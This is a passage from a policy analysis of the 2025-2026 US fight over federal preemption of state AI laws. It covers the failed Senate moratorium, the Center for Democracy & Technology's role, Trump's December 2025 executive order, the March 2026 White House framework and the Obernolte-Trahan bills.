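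The patchwork argument is strongest for rules on how developers build and test their most advanced models, because a developer usually releases the same model nationwide. It is weaker for rules on hiring, where employers already deal with employment laws that differ by state. Either way, it supports uniform national rules, and the moratorium contained none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nonetheless claimed that the bill created "a single national standard for AI," according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*.

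Frazier and Thierer had a stronger argument about Congress's power over interstate commerce. They listed earlier laws that limited state regulation of airlines, trucking and telecommunications, and a 1998 law that restricted taxes on internet access. Some of these laws did not replace state rules with new federal ones. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, thought AI development had a looser connection to interstate commerce than online sales taxes did, but that is a much weaker claim than saying Congress lacked the power. Givens told the retreat "You can't deny the rights of different jurisdictions" to protect their citizens while federal officials fail to do so. This was an argument about policy, and it would be wrong as a statement of constitutional law.

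Givens bases her policy argument on what states can do while Congress does nothing. In a June 3 letter, state lawmakers told Congress that they could respond to AI faster than it could, and that the moratorium would halt experiments just when they were most needed, IAPP reported. Experiments matter to both sides of this dispute because only a state that enforces a law like Colorado's can find out how it affects jobs and discrimination.

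Frazier and Thierer replied that states could keep experimenting with technology-neutral laws. They suggested that a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending" instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending. But the moratorium also named automated decision systems, so it would have blocked that law unless the same requirements applied to other systems doing the same job. Thierer had praised the moratorium for limiting "backdoor AI regulation" through rules on automated decisions. A state could still have required every employer to explain every rejection, however the employer made it, but that would have burdened business much more than Colorado's act.

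### Whether any version was acceptable

The June 25 letter said that no version of the moratorium could be acceptable, and CDT repeated this in its newsletter. Scherer had given the best reason for this position in May. He argued that the moratorium's definitions were so broad that no list of exemptions could leave states enough room to regulate what nearly everyone agrees they should, let alone risks that appear over the next ten years.

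This argument is persuasive against a ten-year ban on nearly all AI rules, but less so against a narrower one. Congress could have written a two-year pause that covered only safety rules for the most advanced models, left hiring and civil rights law alone, and was not tied to broadband funding. People could still have opposed it because of the dangers those models pose, but most of CDT's arguments would not have applied. CDT's absolute position made more sense as a response to the actual bills, since the Senate's revisions kept introducing new problems as they fixed old ones.

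CDT did not reject all preemption. After the vote, Null told StateScoop that "perhaps there could have been a role" for overriding some state laws if Congress had first written a good federal standard with input from the people affected. This fits the distinction Givens drew between harmonizing state rules and suspending them. CDT's disagreement with some supporters of preemption was therefore about what Congress should offer in exchange.

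### How much the vote owed to CDT

Givens said the "overwhelming" vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators of both parties. If Congress wouldn't act, she added, "it shouldn't prevent states from addressing the challenge" (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). The opposition was bipartisan, but the 99 votes overstate its extent, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once the deal had collapsed. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against removal.

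Republicans probably did the most to defeat the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did 40 attorneys general from both parties and more than 260 state legislators. The House Freedom Caucus also turned against it, so the bill might have failed when it returned to the House. Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who had opposed the provision from the start. She explained her withdrawal by saying that it could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives," and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking state laws. The second reason closely resembles CDT's argument about the gap, but she also had her own record on these issues and a Tennessee law protecting musicians' voices to defend.

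CDT did not lead the outside campaign either. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized the coalition of more than 140 groups and led campaigns in which more than 100,000 people contacted Congress, according to Demand Progress (2025). CDT contributed signatures, legal analysis and press statements. Its most timely contribution may have been its criticism of the burden test, because Axios (2025) reported that objections to that language emerged quickly after the deal. But many others criticized the same clause, and nothing on record links CDT's analysis to Blackburn's decision. CDT can fairly claim little more than membership in a successful coalition.

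The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the collapse of Republican support could deter lawmakers from reviving the proposal soon, but Null told StateScoop that states should keep watching Congress "because I suspect we will see this language again."

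## The executive order and the federal bills that followed, July 2025 to December 2026

Null's prediction came true within five months. By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual military policy bill that Congress almost always passes, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). President Trump publicly backed the idea, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he intended to include a version of the moratorium.

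This attempt collapsed faster than the first. It lacked support in the Senate and among the leaders of both parties who were drafting the defense bill, and prominent Republican governors opposed it, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Alan Butler heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes overriding state AI laws. Supporters had chosen a new bill for the moratorium but still had not written the federal protections whose absence had hurt it in July.

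### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. At the ceremony he said that AI developers needed "a central source of approval" and could not get 50 approvals from 50 states. The Colorado AI Act required companies to assess and disclose their systems, but not to get the state's approval to sell or use them. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, made the more familiar complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

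The order gave instructions to several parts of the government, which Hendrix (2025) listed in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make the states concerned ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money not needed for building internet connections. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
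- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.
- White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy.

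The draft law could not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The last exemption would protect laws on benefits software like Michigan's MiDAS, but laws on hiring and lending were not exempt. Sacks said the administration would not push back on child safety laws. But the National Education Policy Center pointed out that the exemptions applied only to the draft law, so under the order the task force could still sue over a child safety law and Commerce could still list one.

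The order named Colorado's act as an example of a bad state law. *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), an analysis by the corporate law firm Gibson Dunn, explained the reasoning behind the phrase "truthful outputs." If hiring software adjusts its recommendations to comply with a state discrimination law, the administration considers the adjusted recommendations less truthful than the originals.

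That reasoning assumes the original output was true. In the Denver example, correcting the applicant's misread experience would have made the ranking more accurate. A ranking also reflects a judgment about what makes a good accountant, which isn't simply true or false. A developer that secretly added points to women's scores might mislead employers, but Colorado's act did not require that.

### Why the order could not void a state law

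The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explained that the Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI laws by executive order, and that Congress has not delegated that power. The Institute for Law & AI added that the order did not purport to preempt anything by itself. It directed agencies to use powers they already had, so the legal force of each instruction depended on the law granting those powers.

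Gibson Dunn thought most of the executive order's methods for challenging state AI laws were weak. The task force would have to show that a state law conflicted with a federal one or interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce. The firm found no federal law likely to preempt the main AI statutes in Colorado or California. Those statutes did not favor local companies over out-of-state ones, and in 2023 the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about burdens on interstate commerce in a case about pork. The FCC mainly regulates telecommunications, which does not include most AI services. The FTC can preempt some state laws by issuing regulations, but not by issuing a policy statement.

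The funding threat was more serious. About $20 billion was at stake across all the states, an average of about $400 million each. Gibson Dunn doubted this would sway many states, especially California, but a small rural state might find the money hard to give up. Butler objected more persuasively that Commerce probably lacked the power to impose the condition. Cruz had tried to get Congress to pass much the same condition in June, which suggests he thought a statute was necessary.

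CDT dismissed the order as a "set of largely toothless directives" because the president "cannot constitutionally preempt state laws," according to Reason's *Donald Trump Tries To Override State AI Regulations via Executive Order* (2025), which named no individual speaker. Like Hall's remark to the New York Times, the statement was right about the order's legal force, but an order can pressure states without legal force of its own.

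Butler had expected the Justice Department to join companies' lawsuits rather than start its own, and in April 2026 it joined xAI's suit against the Colorado act. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, called this the task force's first win and said the court had "fully blocked enforcement." The court had only granted a pause that both xAI and Colorado requested, though Jung's wording suggests a ruling on the merits. Still, Colorado replaced the act within weeks, and the department never had to prove its case. The governor had wanted changes since 2024, so it is unclear how much the federal pressure contributed.

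There are also signs of a wider effect. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws so far that year. It suggested that federal threats might have reduced the number of states regulating AI, though without dramatically reducing the number of laws, so "toothless" was probably too confident a word.

The FTC acted on its instruction on July 1, 2026, by asking for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Governor Polis had signed the replacement for Colorado's law seven weeks earlier. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

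### The White House recommendations of March 2026

On January 28, 2026, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) still asked Congress to suspend certain AI-specific state laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed." Other supporters of preemption had concluded from the moratorium's defeat that suspending state laws before setting federal rules would not work. Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a new consensus that Congress should not preempt state AI laws without a national framework.

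The framework the White House published on March 20 was a four-page recommendation to Congress with no legal force, as Gibson Dunn's *Toward a National AI Policy?* (2026) noted. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard." It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* said the framework covered child safety, data centers, intellectual property, censorship, innovation and workforce development, but in little detail.

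CDT does not appear to have issued a statement on the framework, but its main objection to the moratorium would apply to much of it. Those subjects do not include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. If Congress followed the framework and treated Colorado's notices and explanations as undue burdens, rejected applicants would lose them and get nothing equivalent from federal law.

The administration wanted Congress to enact the framework by the end of 2026, Proskauer reported. Congress had not done so by early December.

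### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first detailed bipartisan proposal. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's AI model Mythos had persuaded her.

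The 269-page draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to report on their systems, submit to outside audits and protect whistleblowers, or face civil penalties, as Samp, Tobey and colleagues explained in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. It would also have required these developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would have barred states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

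Unlike the moratorium, this proposal offered federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. But those duties dealt mainly with disasters, while Givens had worried most about ordinary decisions on jobs, homes and benefits. A state law requiring employers to tell applicants about résumé software would probably have survived, because it does not target model development. A law requiring the software's developer to test for bias before selling it would have been less certain to survive.

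House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the same day. Two weeks later, more than 130 groups urged Congress to reject it too, in a letter that Demand Progress announced in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They warned that the draft would "effectively kill state AI safeguards," which fits the 2025 moratorium better than the draft's ban, which is limited to model development. CDT had signed Demand Progress's letters in 2025 but does not appear to have made its own statement on the draft.

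Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and states' control over their own purchases.

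Those exceptions would protect most of what Colorado's new law requires of employers, but the word "developers" in the preemption clause could leave a gap in regulation. A company that makes résumé software is unlikely to train a model large enough for the federal duties to apply. If a court still counted it as an AI developer under the clause, states could not give it new duties to disclose risks or undergo audits, and it would have no federal duties either. CDT objected to a larger gap of this kind in 2025.

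On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would change the clause to floor preemption, leaving more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The table compares how two kinds of state law would fare.

| Proposal | Employers must tell applicants about screening software | Developers of advanced models must report incidents faster than federal law requires |
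|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable for 10 years | Unenforceable for 10 years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Preempted if an "undue burden" | Preempted if an "undue burden" |
| Draft, June 2026 | Probably survives | Probably unenforceable for 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Survives | New requirements barred for 3 years |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Survives | Survives if more protective |

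The last entry leaves courts to decide whether state or federal law is more protective. That would be difficult if a state required faster reports than federal law but exempted more kinds of incident.

### The case for a single standard

The White House presented uniform rules mainly as help for small companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that one purpose of the December order was to spare AI startups from complying with many different states' rules, ArcaMax reported. Obernolte spoke of a "federal lane" and a "state lane," with the federal government defining its lane first. Almost everyone in the dispute could accept that division, but they disagreed about whether hiring software belonged under federal or state authority.

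The technology industry argued for preemption partly on fiscal grounds. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that CCIA expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, and Broadband Breakfast pointed out that this was CCIA's own assumption.

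CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a Washington conference on December 1, 2026. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. A company subject to both requirements has a harder problem than extra paperwork. Schruers also said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal, and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach.

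Givens had made much the same distinction in 2025, between harmonizing state rules and giving companies a free pass. But Schruers wanted one standard for all 50 states, which a federal floor would not provide. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit consumers as well as industry, but only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute." If companies' main problem is following different rules in different states, a floor solves only part of it.

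The Center for Data Innovation, which had regretted the moratorium's defeat, was willing to accept substantial federal duties. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (2026), its response to the June draft, the center asked Congress to strengthen the independent reviews and update the computing threshold as models improved. It also wanted the scope and length of preemption to take account of states' concerns. This was much closer to CDT's insistence on federal protections than the center's own 2025 position.

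Some on the right also opposed preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted Congress to handle catastrophic risks and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, Keith reported. His objection is strongest if Congress writes rules and then fails to update them. It would matter less if a federal regulator could update the rules, but the White House had asked Congress not to create such a regulator.

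### What CDT would accept

CDT does not appear to have published a list of conditions for a federal standard. Its record suggests it objected to preemption without adequate protections more than to preemption itself. The clearest evidence is Null's comment after the moratorium vote that a good federal standard might have justified overriding some state laws.

Givens's own record is consistent with this. In 2023 she recommended the impact-assessment provision of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that would also have overridden many state privacy laws. Endorsing one provision does not prove that she accepted the bill's preemption, but she evidently did not think preemption made the bill useless. Butler, whose group opposed the 2025 proposals as firmly as CDT did, also contrasted them with the privacy negotiations, which he described as a bipartisan effort to set a federal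 standard while leaving states their authority over everything else.

Givens has been fairly consistent about what a federal standard should contain, asking for disclosure and testing in both 2023 and 2026. A federal law that required them for hiring, lending and public benefits would probably give CDT much of what it wants, even if it overrode some weaker state laws. It is less clear whether CDT would give up a stronger state law to get it. EPIC says Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would make that choice easier but a bill harder to pass.

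The March framework falls well short of these standards. The June draft offered testing and disclosure, but mostly for dangers other than those Givens emphasized. Trahan's November outline looks easiest for CDT to accept because it would leave stronger state laws in place. But it would give job applicants in states without such laws no new protection from biased software.

### Givens on the midterm elections

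Democrats won control of the House in the November 3, 2026, elections. Givens discussed the results on a panel that Tech Policy Press published three days later (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*). She said people were calling it an election about affordability, but she saw a broader theme of voters "feeling deeply disempowered" by the economy and the government. Voters, she said, kept hearing about a massive transformation of the country while lawmakers "sit idly by." She concluded that "the American people want action."

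She wanted "governments" to respond and mentioned both Congress and state legislators, but she did not bring up preemption or say which should take the lead. Her remarks were consistent with support for a national standard. Brian Chen of Data & Society, who was on the same panel, was more cautious about what the vote meant. He thought public opposition to AI and data centers was clear, but that it was still unclear which policies would matter most to voters.

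The new majority may not favor the kind of national standard industry wanted. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published by the Center for Data Innovation on November 16, Daniel Castro warned that progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite behind pauses in AI development and expansive regulation. He hoped instead for a coalition of moderates that would combine safeguards with faster adoption. Companies that want Congress to override the states would have to accept whatever rules such a Congress wrote.

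Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce their bill if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January. It would then need to get through the Senate and past a White House that has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).
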